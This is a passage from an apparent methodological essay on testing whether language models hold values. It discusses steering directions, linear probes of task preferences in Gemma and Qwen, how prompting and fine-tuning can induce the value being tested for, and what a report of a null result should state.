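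A tester may also see no change because they chose the wrong direction, so a failure with one direction doesn't rule out that the model represents the value in another way. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studied how a tuned Llama model handles conflicting instructions. The direction that best separated the cases scored only 0.156 when the researchers used it for steering, and it caused refusals and repetition. An average of four other directions scored 0.530. Similarly, in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, some features that failed one test of their effect passed another, in which the researchers switched them on where they were normally inactive.

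The evidence on human wellbeing so far is mostly about whether models represent it. A single direction in the output of text-embedding-ada-002, an OpenAI model that turns text into lists of numbers, is enough to identify the more pleasant of two experiences in 73.7% of test pairs. One pair describes a new toothbrush whose bristles either feel soft or hurt the gums. The direction carries information about what people enjoy, but the model doesn't choose anything, so the result shows knowledge of a value rather than a preference.

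Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) set a higher standard for identifying a representation of what a model favours in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They had two tuned models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, choose between pairs of tasks, and trained a linear probe to predict these preferences from activations. The probe's direction had to predict new choices, track changes in the preferences, and change the choices when the researchers added it to the activations.

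In Gemma, the probe did all three. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with preferences among new tasks. It rated harmless tasks above harmful ones for the ordinary assistant, but did the reverse when the prompt called for an evil persona. A probe trained on the text alone didn't reverse its ratings, so wording alone didn't explain the change. Adding the direction to one task and subtracting it from the other moved the probability of choosing the first from about 1% to about 99%, while a random direction had no effect.

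Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of a preference that stayed the same behind every persona. They didn't test base models, so we can't infer from their study that a base model has a direction representing such a preference.

Whether a value that a model represents but doesn't use counts as a value depends on the definition. It isn't a disposition to choose or a tilt, because it doesn't affect what the model writes, and it isn't a steering representation either. The best argument for counting it is that light tuning might connect it to the output. But tuning could make the model act either for or against the value. Unless the tester can show that one connection is easier to make than the other, "knowledge of the value" describes the finding better.

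### Why more effort helps less with values

If a base model solves hundreds of new arithmetic problems after better prompting or light tuning, the solutions are genuine however much effort it took to get them, provided that the tester didn't supply the answers. If the model still fails after a great deal of effort, the null result is more convincing than it would be after a little.

When testing for values, the same effort can create the value the tester is looking for. When Gilg and colleagues added "you adore cheese" to the prompt, the models chose tasks about cheese more often. Rozado fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5, one on about 34,000 pieces of left-leaning text and the other on about 32,000 pieces of right-leaning text, and the copies then scored on opposite sides of the political spectrum on questionnaires. A tester who kept tuning until a political leaning appeared could have found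 either leaning, depending on the training text.

Extra effort raises the sensitivity of both kinds of test, but in a test of values it also raises the false-positive rate. Kaur gives two illustrative procedures that each succeed 90% of the time when their target is present. When it is absent, one succeeds 10% of the time and the other 85%. If the odds start even, a success with the more selective procedure raises the probability that the target is present to 90%, and a failure lowers it to 10%. With the less selective one, a success raises it to only 51%, and a failure lowers it to 40%. A prompt that can make almost any model express a value is like the less selective procedure, so neither its successes nor its failures provide much evidence about the model.

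Testers can also make the mistake of putting too little effort into eliciting a value. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) proposes criteria for judging experiments. It classes evidence as insufficient if the prompts clearly suppress or artificially induce a result, or if the experimenters never varied how they elicited the behaviour. A tester can address the risks of missing a value and of inducing one by fixing the amount of prompting and tuning in advance and using the same amount to elicit the opposite value. If both attempts fail, the test is probably too weak.

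### Reporting that a value is absent

*What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which concerns models' explanations of their own behaviour, recommends that a negative result support only the conclusion "not established". One failed intervention shows that a particular change, in a particular place and at a particular strength, produced no evidence. The same restraint suits tests of values, and a tester can make the claim precise by stating:

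- which value the test was for, and whether "having" it means a tilt, a disposition in some situation or something else
- the exact model and training checkpoint, and any light tuning
- the personas, kinds of document and languages in the prompts
- the readout, and the share of answers that were usable
- the adjusted response with its margin of error, and how far answers varied between prompts
- how many separate prompts there were, as well as how many samples
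- which positive controls the test passed, how strong their leanings were, and how often it found a leaning in models without one
- how much effort went into eliciting the value, and what the same effort did for its opposite

In a hypothetical example, a tester gives a base model 1,000 different letters to an English advice column, each asking whether to be honest or tactful. The model gives usable advice in 900 cases and recommends honesty in 51% of them, with a 95% interval from 48% to 54%. The same test finds a planted 60/40 leaning in 19 of 20 control models and a planted 55/45 leaning in 17 of 20. The tester can conclude that the model probably has no leaning as strong as 55/45 between honesty and tact in advice columns. The test doesn't show whether the model would lean one way in a story or a courtroom transcript.
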